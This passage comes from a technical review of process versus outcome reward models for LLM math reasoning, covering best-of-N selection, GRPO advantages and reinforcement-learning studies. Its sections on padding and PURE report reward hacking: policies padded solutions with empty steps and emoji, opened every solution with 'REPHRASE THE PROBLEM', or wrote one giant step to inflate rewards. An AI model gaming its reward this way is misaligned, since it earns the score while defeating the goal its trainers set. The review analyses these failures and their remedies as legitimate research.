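The same researchers argue that scoring step by step becomes less reliable as solutions get longer. Let *u<sub>t</sub>* be the true probability that step *t* is right, given that all the earlier ones are. The probability that a solution with *T* steps is right is then the product of the *u<sub>t</sub>*. If a PRM multiplies its own estimates *û<sub>t</sub>*, its total error on a logarithmic scale is

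Δ = Σ (log *û<sub>t</sub>* − log *u<sub>t</sub>*).

The proof assumes that the random part of the error has an average variance of at least σ² per step. It also assumes that errors affect each other only within *k* steps, with a covariance no lower than −ρ, so that they cannot fully cancel out. The expected squared error then satisfies

E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2*k*ρ) *T*,

where σ² is greater than 2*k*ρ. The lower bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose the errors are unrelated and σ is 0.1. The typical error in a four-step solution is then at least 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.2. For 100 steps it is at least 1, or a factor of about 2.7.

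Lee and colleagues prove that the ORM's error has a bound that does not depend on solution length. But they assume that the error's average size and variance have such a bound, so the contrast between the two models is largely built into the assumptions. The PRM bound also applies to multiplied step scores, whereas their discriminative PRM used the lowest step score. A further test covered 14 subjects, all but one outside mathematics, and used step labels from a language model. The discriminative PRM and ORM did about equally well, the generative ORM did best, and both PRMs became less accurate on longer solutions.

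Self-correction is a separate problem for PRMs. A policy may miscalculate, notice the mistake, fix it and reach the correct answer, but a PRM that has learned to treat everything after a first error as wrong will still reject the solution. The researchers tested this on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end in a correct answer. The ORMs were much better than the PRMs at recognising these answers as correct. Larger ORMs did better than smaller ones, while larger PRMs did worse.

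An ORM could succeed at this task by memorising answers. To test for this, the researchers replaced the steps before the final one with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' performance dropped significantly, and dropped more for the larger models, so they were relying partly on the reasoning.

These appear to be the same 521 solutions on which the Qwen team tested its PRMs, since the definition and the count match. Zhang and colleagues count a PRM's rejection of such a solution as a success because the reasoning contains an error, while Lee and colleagues count it as a failure because the answer is right. Neither study separates solutions in which the mistake is later corrected from those that reach the right answer by luck. Rejecting a lucky solution is correct, but rejecting a corrected one may be too strict.

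### Policies that write long traces

Self-correction matters more for newer policies trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, because their traces often include false starts and second attempts. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM to select solutions from two such policies, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams and a Chinese competition, CNMO 2024. With 64 solutions per problem, for each policy, the PRM and majority voting had identical scores on all three exams.

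For QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, both methods scored 76.7%, although 93.3% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 64. The PRM may have been a weaker judge than the policies, since it scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 83.7 for QwQ-32B and 83.5 for DeepSeek-R1. Each policy gained one or two problems on some exams when it judged its own solutions.

Self-judgement was unreliable on the hardest problems. On one of them, QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions, only two of which were correct. Feng and colleagues did not test an ORM. Each exam had 30 problems or fewer, so they could not have detected a small benefit from the PRM.

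A July 2026 experiment did include an ORM. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and gave the same solutions to several selectors. The ORM, AceMath-72B-RM, came from a different developer from the two PRMs. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Selector | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
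| Qwen PRM, 7B | 92.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| AceMath ORM, 72B | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 |
| Vote across different models | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Upper bound | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 |

The ORM beat the larger PRM by five problems on MATH-500, two on AIME 2024 and one on AIME 2025. These margins are too small to show that ORMs are better, and the models' training data differed. But the results also don't show the advantage that OpenAI found for PRMs. On MATH-500, only 17 problems separated majority voting from the upper bound, so there is almost no room to distinguish good selectors on this benchmark.

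The most accurate selector was a vote among language models, not a reward model. Qwen3-235B and three other models each solved the problem once, and Liu chose the solution whose answer most of them shared. Models from different developers tend to make different mistakes, so they are less likely to agree on a wrong answer than repeated samples from one model are. The experiment tested a strong recent policy, but Liu's prompt asked for numbered steps, so it did not test long traces with false starts.

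Weighting votes by a reward model's scores can also work better than OpenAI's method of picking the single highest-scoring solution. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) tested a trained verifier on 32 solutions per problem from a policy that reasons at length. The verifier scored only the finished solutions, after the researchers had removed the preceding reasoning. On AIME 2024, its top choice was correct 79.1% of the time, compared with 83.4% for majority voting and 85.6% for voting weighted by its scores. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) likewise found that an ORM's scores were more useful for weighting votes than for choosing one solution.

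*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) argues that PRMs have trouble with long traces when steps depend on much earlier ones or the reasoning branches. It proposes a reward model that judges the whole trace instead. None of these experiments compared a PRM and an ORM trained on the same long traces, so they don't show which kind of label works better for such traces.

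In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reported that adding outcome labels to the process labels used to train a PRM raised its average best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 across six policies from 72.1% to 73.4%. A new way of combining the two kinds of label raised it to 74.4%.

A proof may have no final answer to vote on, so choosing between proofs is a different test. *LeanPRM* (2026) compared verifiers that chose among 16 proofs of each statement. One trained on PRM800K picked a correct proof 33.2% of the time, barely better than the 32.4% expected from random choice. It accepted about 79% of all proofs, although graders judged only 30% correct. A verifier trained on step labels grounded in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time. For PRM800K, OpenAI's labellers had judged solutions to problems with short final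 answers, and training on those labels helped little in choosing between proofs in this experiment.

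## Step rewards in reinforcement learning, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 Lightman and colleagues used reward models only to select solutions, so their study did not test whether step rewards also train a better policy. In DeepMind's 2022 comparison, PRM-RL had done no better than ORM-RL, which gave little reason to expect that they would. Over the next year, researchers found that adding a PRM's scores to the reward helped little and could ruin a policy, because the policy learned to get more reward by writing more steps. The largest reported gains came from rewarding each step for how much it changed the chance of reaching the right answer, rather than for being correct.

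### A first test with a small model

In November 2023, Pan, Lialin and colleagues, in *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, used both kinds of reward model to train the language model OPT-1.3B. They first fine-tuned it on worked solutions, then trained a PRM and an ORM, each with 300 million parameters, on PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of human step labels. Finally, they trained OPT-1.3B on GSM8K and MATH problems with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

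The best PRM version raised accuracy on GSM8K by 33% relative to the fine-tuned policy but lowered it on MATH. The ORM raised accuracy on MATH by about 18%, again in relative terms, and did not improve it on GSM8K. (A caption in the paper says that it lowered it.)

These percentages sound large because the policy solved so few problems. Pan and colleagues give the baseline accuracies only in a chart, but two side runs, each trained on just one dataset, scored between 0.5% and 2.6%. If the baseline on GSM8K were 3%, a relative gain of 33% would be one percentage point, or 13 of the 1,319 test problems. On MATH, where they tested on about 500 problems, a relative gain of 18% would be four or five problems if the baseline were 5%.

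The design also limits what the result can show about step rewards. Pan and colleagues merged the PRM's step scores into a single reward, given to the policy at the end of the solution, instead of rewarding each step separately. Of the four ways of merging they tried, taking the average or the lowest score reduced accuracy on both datasets. Taking the highest score worked best on GSM8K, but that rule gives a solution with one good step the full reward even if other steps are wrong. The gain is therefore very unlikely to have come from penalising wrong steps.

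The ORM was trained on labels that recorded whether any step in the solution was wrong, so it too depended on human judgements of steps, not on final answers. The policy and reward models were small, and training settings differed between runs, so the experiment is very weak evidence for either kind of supervision.

### How GRPO turns scores into training signals

Math-Shepherd's experiment, a month later, used larger policies, and the PRM did better by 0.8 to 2.4 points. In February 2024 some of the same researchers returned to the question at the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs fewer computing resources.

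PPO needs a value network, a second model that predicts the reward from each point in a solution. PPO reinforces tokens that lead to more reward than predicted. The value network is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. GRPO has no value network. Instead, the policy generates a group of solutions to the same problem (64 in DeepSeek's main run), and the algorithm compares each solution with the rest of the group.

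With outcome supervision, the reward model gives solution *i* a single score *r<sub>i</sub>*. Every token in the solution then gets the same training signal, called its advantage:

A<sub>i</sub> = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

With process supervision, a PRM scores every step. Let *r<sub>i,k</sub>* be the score of step *k* in solution *i*, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of all the step scores in the group. A token in step *j* gets the sum of the normalised scores from that step to the end:

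A<sub>i,j</sub> = Σ<sub>k ≥ j</sub> (*r<sub>i,k</sub>* − μ) / σ.

Because of this sum, the number of steps matters. Suppose a group contains three traces for the pencil problem: the correct one, the same one padded with three sentences that restate known facts, and the wrong one. The PRM gives 0.9 to every sound step and 0.1 to the mistake. In the outcome version, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The 12 step scores have a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so after normalization each sound step adds 0.30 to the sum and the mistake subtracts 3.32.

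| Solution | Steps | Outcome advantage, all steps | Process advantage, first step | Process advantage, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trace | 3 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Padded correct trace | 6 | 0.71 | 1.81 | 0.30 |
| Wrong trace | 3 | −1.41 | −2.71 | −3.32 |

The outcome version gives both correct solutions the same advantage. The process version gives the opening step of the padded solution twice the advantage it gives the identical step in the short one, although the padding contributes nothing. GRPO also averages over the tokens in each solution, which reduces this difference but does not remove it. If all steps are equally long, the average advantage is 1.06 for the padded solution and 0.60 for the short one.

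*SocialRL* (2026), a paper on training models for conversation, rewrites the sum in a form that makes the cause plain. Without discounting of later rewards, it becomes

A = (*R* − μ*n*) / σ,

where *R* is the total of the remaining scores and *n* is the number of remaining steps. An extra step raises the total if it scores above the group's mean and lowers it otherwise. In the pencil example, a sound step that scored only 0.8 would count slightly against its solution. Later methods have avoided the sum. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes one that averages the step scores, mixes the average with the correctness of the answer, and gives the result as one reward at the end.

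### What DeepSeek measured

Shao and colleagues compared the two versions of GRPO on a 1.3-billion-parameter policy. The process version did better on both benchmarks they tested, but they show this only as curves in a chart. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) puts the gain at 1 to 2 percentage points. GRPO raised the MATH score of DeepSeek's better-known 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7%, but the researchers did not compare the two kinds of reward at that size.

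Both reward models learned from final answers. As in Math-Shepherd's experiment, no run of the main algorithm used a plain final-answer reward. Shao and colleagues also warned that reinforcement learning relies completely on its reward, however noisy it is. They cited an estimate, from a discussion on PRM800K's GitHub page, that about 20% of the dataset's annotations are wrong.

Even the outcome version of GRPO gives some information about steps. When several solutions in a group begin with the same words, GRPO reinforces the shared beginning according to how well those solutions did on average. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that this is equivalent to training with Monte Carlo step rewards, though the equivalence matters only where solutions share a beginning.

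*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, March 2024) compared step rewards with a final-answer reward alone and found no benefit from adding them. The experiments used PPO to train Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K. With only a final-answer reward, the models reached 44% and 51% respectively. When steps that matched the reference solution were also rewarded, they reached 43% and 50%. With rewards from an outcome reward model (ORM), they reached 46% and 51%, whether its scores were used throughout the solution or only at the end.

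The matching rewards reduced the variety of solutions more than final-answer rewards did. With 96 attempts per problem, the smaller policy found at least one correct answer to 77% of the problems after training on final answers, but to only 71% after training with the matching rewards. The larger policy fell from 85% to 81% in the same comparison. A reward for matching the reference may discourage other valid routes. Because it is a crude form of process supervision, the result is only weak evidence about the effect of a good PRM.

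### A policy that padded its solutions

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (October 2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues tested whether a learned reward model helps when added to a final-answer reward. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and gave it 5 points for a correct answer. In some runs they added an ORM's score, and in others a PRM's score of up to 1 point per step. They trained the PRM on Monte Carlo labels computed by Math-Shepherd's method.

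The table gives the percentage of MATH test problems solved, both when the policy always chose the most likely next token and when it sampled at random. "Clip" and "Delta" are remedies that Gao and colleagues developed.

| Reward in training | Most likely token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Final answer only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Final answer + ORM | 30.6 | 27.1 |
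| Final answer + PRM, after 1 epoch | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Final answer + normalised PRM, after 2 epochs | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| Final answer + normalised PRM, after 5 epochs | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| Final answer + PRM with Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Final answer + PRM with Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Final answer + PRM with Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Adding the outcome reward model (ORM) to the final-answer check made no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because an ORM only estimates whether the answer is correct, which the check already determines exactly. ORM-RL did better than final-answer RL in DeepMind's 2022 comparison, but there the ORM was used to select which solutions to imitate.

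With the PRM added, the policy solved less than half as many problems after one pass through the training problems (an epoch) as it had before training. Its solutions became much longer and contained many more steps, which did not happen in the run with the ORM.

In one example, the policy was asked for the tenth term of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It wrote "Understand pattern", which the PRM scored at 0.98, then "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97, and continued until its steps were single words or an emoji. The rewards for this solution totalled 146.42. Since each step could earn at most 1 point, the solution must have had more than 140 steps, and the 5 points for a correct answer were almost irrelevant.

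This is reward hacking, because the policy earned a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The PRM had learned to distinguish wrong steps from right ones, and an empty step isn't wrong. Even the emoji earned 0.20. Since no score is negative, a policy can always increase the total by writing another step.

Gao and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis by padding a finished solution. The PRM's total score rose when they added nonsense steps such as "Step done" or repeated a step from the middle. Two common remedies, a fixed penalty per step and dividing the rewards by the number of steps, still gave some padded versions a higher score than the original. Normalising the step scores, as DeepSeek had done, only delayed the collapse, as the table shows.

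Their own remedies limit the total. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and cuts off anything above zero:

reward for step *k* = min(*r<sub>k</sub>* − η, 0).

Most sound steps then earn nothing and poor steps cost something, so padding cannot pay. Delta gives each step the difference between its own score and the next one:

reward for step *k* = *r<sub>k</sub>* − *r<sub>k+1</sub>*.

The next-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets none because the final-answer reward already covers it. Adding up the rewards from any step onwards cancels the later scores and leaves only that step's score. In the pencil example, the short and padded correct traces would both total 0.9, however many restatements the policy added.

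With both remedies, the PRM became slightly useful. Gao and colleagues compared it with the final-answer reward alone on six policies with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When the policies always generated the most likely token, accuracy on MATH changed by −0.4 to +0.9 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance because each accuracy has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.7 points. With random sampling, all six policies improved on MATH, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, which is better evidence of a real but small benefit. On GSM8K, the gains with random sampling were 0 to 0.8 points.

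### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues, also writing in October 2024, argued that a step reward should measure progress:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it.

Restating the problem then earns about zero reward, because it doesn't change the chance of success. The researchers also tried rewarding the chance of success itself. The policy learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", which scored well because a capable model could still solve the problem after that step. Gao and colleagues found the same weakness.

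The chance of success depends on which policy finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues point out that if it is the policy in training, rewarding progress adds nothing to a final-answer reward. Progress is Q − V, where Q is the policy's chance of success after a step and V is its chance before the step. Averaged over many samples, training on final answers already weights each step by Q. Subtracting V does not change the average update, because V is the same for every step the policy might have written at that point, so the effective weight is already Q − V. An extra reward of α(Q − V) makes the total weight (1 + α)(Q − V), which moves the policy in the same direction but faster, as a higher learning rate would.

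This argument assumes exact averages, but real training estimates them from a few samples. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), from the same month, found that better estimates help. It kept the final-answer reward but replaced PPO's value network with estimates from nine fresh completions from each step. The value network had done little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. The new method reached higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. It matched PPO's best result in a third of the time with a 1.1-billion-parameter policy and in two-thirds of the time with a 7-billion-parameter one. Credit for individual steps can therefore improve training even when the only reward is for the final answer.

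To get information that the policy's own progress cannot supply, Setlur and colleagues measured progress under a second policy, which they call the prover. A prover that always succeeds is useless, since no step changes its chances, and so is one that always fails. Suppose a step raises the original policy's chance of success from 10% to 30%. One way to build a stronger prover is to give that policy *K* attempts and count a success if any attempt works, so that its chance is 1 − (1 − Q)<sup>*K*</sup>:

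| Prover | Before the step | After the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| 4 attempts | 34% | 76% | 42 points |
| 32 attempts | 97% | almost 100% | 3 points |

The prover with four attempts makes the good step stand out most. The researchers also proved a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy, assuming that all the chances of success are known exactly. The bound grows with

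variance of the prover's progress + average of (prover's progress × policy's progress),

both taken over the steps the policy might write. A good prover must therefore distinguish between these steps without ranking them too differently from the policy itself. It need not be stronger than the policy.

### Results with the progress reward

The researchers trained a model with 9 billion parameters to predict progress, using Monte Carlo estimates from final answers. They first used it to guide search on MATH, with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters as the policies. Search guided by the progress scores combined with the policy's own chance of success was over 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. According to the abstract, it needed 1.5 to 5 times less computation for the same accuracy.

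Part of that lead came from searching step by step rather than from the scores. When the same scores were used only to rank finished solutions from the 9-billion-parameter policy, the gain over the ORM was about 4%. The choice of prover affected the results in the way the theory predicts. For the smallest policy, a prover with four attempts did better than one with two or 32. The 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover for the largest policy than that policy itself.

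In reinforcement learning, adding the progress reward made the 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies over 6% more accurate than outcome rewards alone, and they needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. In the main text, the accuracy gain is over 7%. Setlur and colleagues call the comparison run "ORM-RL", but their formula for it uses the final-answer check itself as the reward. Their step reward therefore beat training on the final-answer check alone, a baseline that Math-Shepherd and DeepSeek had left out. The gain over that baseline was far larger than the one Gao and colleagues got with their PRM.

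The researchers attribute the gain to exploration. A final-answer reward discourages every step in a failed solution, including the good ones, whereas a progress reward still encourages steps that brought the prover closer to the answer. The measurements fit this explanation. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the smaller policy trained on progress solved over 7% more problems than the one trained on outcomes alone. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained policy did worse than the fine-tuned model it started from.

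The saving in samples does not include the computation needed to build the reward model. For each policy, Setlur and colleagues collected over 300,000 partial solutions and completed each about 20 times, for a total of about 6 million completions. The smaller policy's reinforcement learning ran for 10,000 iterations with a batch size of 32, or about 320,000 solutions if each batch held 32 solutions. Labelling therefore required far more generated text than the training it sped up, although one reward model can be reused in many runs. The smaller policy also had the advantage of learning from a reward model over four times its own size, which the run with final-answer rewards did not have.

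Setlur and colleagues argue that process rewards should not mainly judge whether steps are correct, because a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer. A mistaken step can even earn a large progress reward. In the false positive for the pencil problem, most attempts to continue from the second step would fail, but the last step reaches the correct answer by a second mistake. That step raises the chance of success to certainty, so its progress reward is large. Like the other studies of these two years, theirs graded policies on final answers, so none of the results show whether step rewards made the reasoning sounder.

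## Step rewards in reinforcement learning, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that had learned to reason mainly from final-answer rewards, and reported that it had tried and abandoned PRMs. Other researchers have since gained a few percentage points from step scores, usually by using them to adjust a final-answer reward rather than replace it. Most of these gains were in small policies. A November 2026 study that counted the computation needed for step rewards found that training on final answers alone did better.

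### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, with GRPO, which compares each solution with others to the same problem. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning and answer inside the right tags. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the solutions grew much longer as the model began to check and revise its work. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek added worked examples, further fine-tuning and a reward for keeping to one language, but the main reward on mathematics problems was still for a correct answer.

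DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, whether a PRM or an ORM. It gives three reasons for abandoning PRMs:

- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
- A policy inevitably learns to exploit a PRM, and retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

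DeepSeek found that PRMs were good at ranking finished solutions and guiding search, but judged their benefit in its large-scale reinforcement learning too small for the extra computation. It gives no accuracy figures for these attempts, so this is an account of experience rather than a controlled comparison. DeepSeek also says its failures do not mean PRMs cannot work. R1-Zero shows how far final-answer rewards can take a strong base model, but it remains unknown whether step rewards would have taken it further.

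### Training on step scores alone

Later experiments support DeepSeek's third reason. In August 2026, *Don't Peek at the Answer* reported training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on scores from three PRMs, without any final-answer labels. In all three runs, accuracy fell from about 53% to 2.2% or lower within about 40 updates. Another method without answer labels reached 64.4%, so the missing labels alone do not explain the collapse.

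*Stop Summation* (2025) attributes such failures mainly to adding up step rewards. Its method, PURE, credits each step with the lowest reward among that step and the ones after it, rather than their sum, so padding a solution with sound steps doesn't earn more credit.

The training records in *Logs of PURE* suggest that final answers matter too. One set of runs combined PRM rewards on 8,000 problems with final-answer rewards on some or all of them. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 48.3% with 80 known answers, 53.3% with 800 and 50.9% with all 8,000. With all 8,000 answers, the ordinary summed form also trained stably and reached 51.2%, so enough final answers prevented the collapse without the new formula.

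The logs also record the opposite of padding, in a variant of the algorithm that favoured solutions with fewer steps. The policy learned to write its whole solution as a single, very long step. This is relevant to DeepSeek's first reason, because the policy determines where its steps begin and end.

### Keeping the final answer in charge

The more successful methods judge solutions by their final answers and use step scores for finer distinctions. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) use a PRM only to choose which solutions the policy learns from. Their method, PROF, generates more solutions than it needs and separates those with correct answers from those with wrong ones. It keeps the correct solutions with the highest average step scores. From the wrong ones, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest scores. GRPO then trains the policy on the kept solutions,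 using only the final-answer reward. In the pencil problem, the filter should keep the correct trace and drop the false positive.

The researchers trained three policies on a collection of about 860,000 problems, with step scores from the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks:

| Policy | GRPO | GRPO with PRM scores added to the reward | PROF, correct solutions filtered by score | PROF, both groups filtered by score |
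|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Adding the PRM's scores to the reward made every policy worse than plain GRPO, and solutions became long and repetitive. Using the same scores as a filter helped in five of the six cases. Filtering at random did only slightly better than GRPO, so the PRM's ranking contributed. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, though, 1.3 points of the 1.8-point gain come from AMC 2023, a set of only 40 problems.

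Ye and colleagues also used the language model Claude to look for flaws in solutions with correct answers. It found them in 26% of the 7-billion-parameter model's correct solutions before training. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 66% of the flawed ones, whereas discarding a random half would remove about 50%. After training, the share of flawed solutions was 8% with GRPO and 6% with PROF. Most of the fall from 26% therefore also occurred with GRPO, which uses no step scores, although the figures before and after training come from different samples.

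In April 2026, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to keep PRM scores in the training signal. They were concerned that a PRM can give high scores to fluent solutions with wrong answers. Their method, PROGRS, leaves the scores of correct solutions unchanged and adjusts the others:

adjusted score = PRM score − average PRM score of the wrong solutions to the same problem.

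The adjusted scores of the wrong solutions average zero, so as a group they gain no reward from being fluent. In one example, the policy had to find the largest possible value of (wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. It assumed that all four were equal and answered 3/4, but the correct answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The PRM gave this neat but wrong solution 0.736. Subtracting 0.643, the average score of the wrong solutions to that problem, left an adjusted score of only 0.093.

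Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest level of MATH and compared PROGRS with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only final answers. With eight solutions per problem, PROGRS scored 74.9% on MATH-500 and DAPO scored 68.4%. DAPO reached 69.7% with 16 solutions per problem. Without the adjustment, PROGRS fell to 67.8%, slightly below DAPO. PROGRS also lowers the score of solutions whose step scores fluctuate sharply, and removing that penalty reduced accuracy to 71.8%. The researchers acknowledge that matching the number of solutions doesn't account for the computation needed to run the PRM, which had over four times as many parameters as the policy.

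Step scores can also give the policy something to learn from when every solution to a problem is wrong. With GRPO, the policy otherwise learns nothing from these solutions, because they all earn the same reward. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, the method in *VeriGate* (2026) uses the PRM only where final answers provide no signal.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, do without a PRM. They divide each solution into segments, append the known correct answer after each one, and measure how probable the policy finds that answer:

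progress of a segment = probability of the correct answer after it − probability before it.

The method multiplies this progress by 1.2 and adds it to the final-answer signal. If a step in the pencil problem raised the probability of "15" from 0.3 to 0.5, its tokens would receive an extra 0.24. Measuring progress this way requires no extra completions.

After training on the 7,500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 43.6% accuracy on four benchmarks with the method, compared with 41.0% with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 52.3%, compared with 51.2%. Solutions were 11% to 14% shorter. In a separate test on MATH, accuracy was 72.0% with both signals, 68.8% with the final-answer signal alone, and 50.1% with the progress signal alone. Using a conventional PRM in the same training setup lowered GRPO's average by 0.3 points for the smaller model and raised it by 0.8 points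 for the larger one.

PRIME, which Ganqu Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns its step rewards from final-answer labels. It uses the log-probability ratio that Yuan and colleagues had shown could score steps without step labels, and keeps updating the reward model as the policy trains. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested the public 7-billion-parameter PRIME model, which averaged 50.1%, slightly below their GRPO model. PRIME scored higher on MATH (78.3% against 75.4%) and OlympiadBench (42.2% against 36.8%) but much lower on AIME 2024 (15.0% against 30.0%). Wang, Zhu and colleagues did not retrain PRIME in their own setup, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of its rewards.

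### A GSM8K result that points the other way

In July 2026, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* reported that step rewards alone did best. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K, using step rewards, final-answer rewards or a mixture. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems and examined the reasoning on 45 of them, for four of the six versions:

| Reward | Accuracy | Share of valid traces | Share of steps matching the reference |
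|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 33.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 50% steps, 50% final answer | 57.4% | – | – |
| 10% steps, 90% final answer | 49.3% | – | – |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 0.40 | 0.77 |

The step reward is the share of a solution's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions much longer than the reference. This reward partly reflects the outcome, because the last calculation in a reference solution normally produces the final answer. A small policy also receives partial credit for solutions that go wrong near the end.

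Matching calculations against a reference does not test the reasoning behind them, so it can penalise valid routes that the reference does not take and reward faulty steps. In the pencil problem, the false positive contains 12 + 3 = 15, which is also the last calculation in the correct trace, so its faulty step could earn credit.

The paper's table contradicts the abstract's claims that step rewards produced more valid steps than final-answer rewards did and solutions closer in length to the reference. About 10 of the 45 traces were valid with step rewards only, compared with 18 with final-answer rewards only and 25 before training. The average deviation from the reference length was 6.5 steps with step rewards and 3.6 with final-answer rewards. The policy trained only to match reference steps also had the lowest share of matching steps on these problems. The gap between 10 and 18 valid traces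 could be due to chance, but the drop from 25 to 10 probably is not.

The researchers ran each version once and describe the ten-point gap in accuracy as indicative, not statistically confirmed. Adding a small step reward to the final-answer reward lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, which they attribute to conflicting signals. The drop could equally be due to results varying by several points from run to run. In 2024, Havrilla, Du and colleagues added a similar matching reward to a final-answer reward on GSM8K, with much larger policies, and found no benefit. In the 2026 experiment, the version with 10% of the reward on the final answer had high accuracy and the most valid traces. This fits the other studies better than the main result does.

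### Equal budgets

Most of these comparisons give each method the same number of updates or solutions. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead gave each method the same number of generated tokens, and also compared the methods at equal training time. They wrote down their main hypotheses and comparisons before each study. The studies comprised 1,668 training runs on six models.

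Their main step reward used Monte Carlo estimates. They cut each solution at five points, sampled four completions from each point, and rewarded each segment for how much it changed the success rate. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, this beat GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. But the completions used 91% of the generated tokens, so training with the step reward got through only 50 updates on the same budget as 584 GRPO updates.

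They also tried fewer completions. The table shows how far the step reward fell behind GRPO, averaged over 12 random seeds:

| Completions from each cut | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.9 points | 7.8 points |
| 2 | 11.2 points | 5.1 points |
| 1 | 6.8 points | 2.2 points |

The gap is smaller at equal training time because a computer can generate completions in large batches faster than it can train on them. GRPO also did better at equal token counts on GSM8K and with three Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

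GRPO used up its token budget in under half an hour on one H200 processor, so the experiment measures early learning. A step reward might still raise accuracy at the end of a long run. The result also does not apply to GRPO-VPS, which needs no completions, or to a PRM whose labels can be reused across many training runs.

In a separate set of runs with the same number of updates, adding the Monte Carlo reward with a low weight made no difference beyond a margin of three points, and a high weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. In 43 runs with Qwen2.5-7B, no version with step rewards had a higher average gain than rewarding final answers alone. Step rewards did better only in some pilot runs with Phi-4, each with a single seed.

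Singh and colleagues also tested whether the step reward moved the policy toward higher accuracy. They isolated the part of each update that final-answer training could not have produced by reweighting whole solutions, and compared it with an independent estimate of what would raise accuracy. The two matched closely, with an average cosine of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. When the step reward had the high weight, the match stayed close even as accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. A step reward can therefore appear sound on a fixed batch of solutions and still make the policy worse when training gives it too much weight.

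### Small models and the choice of baseline

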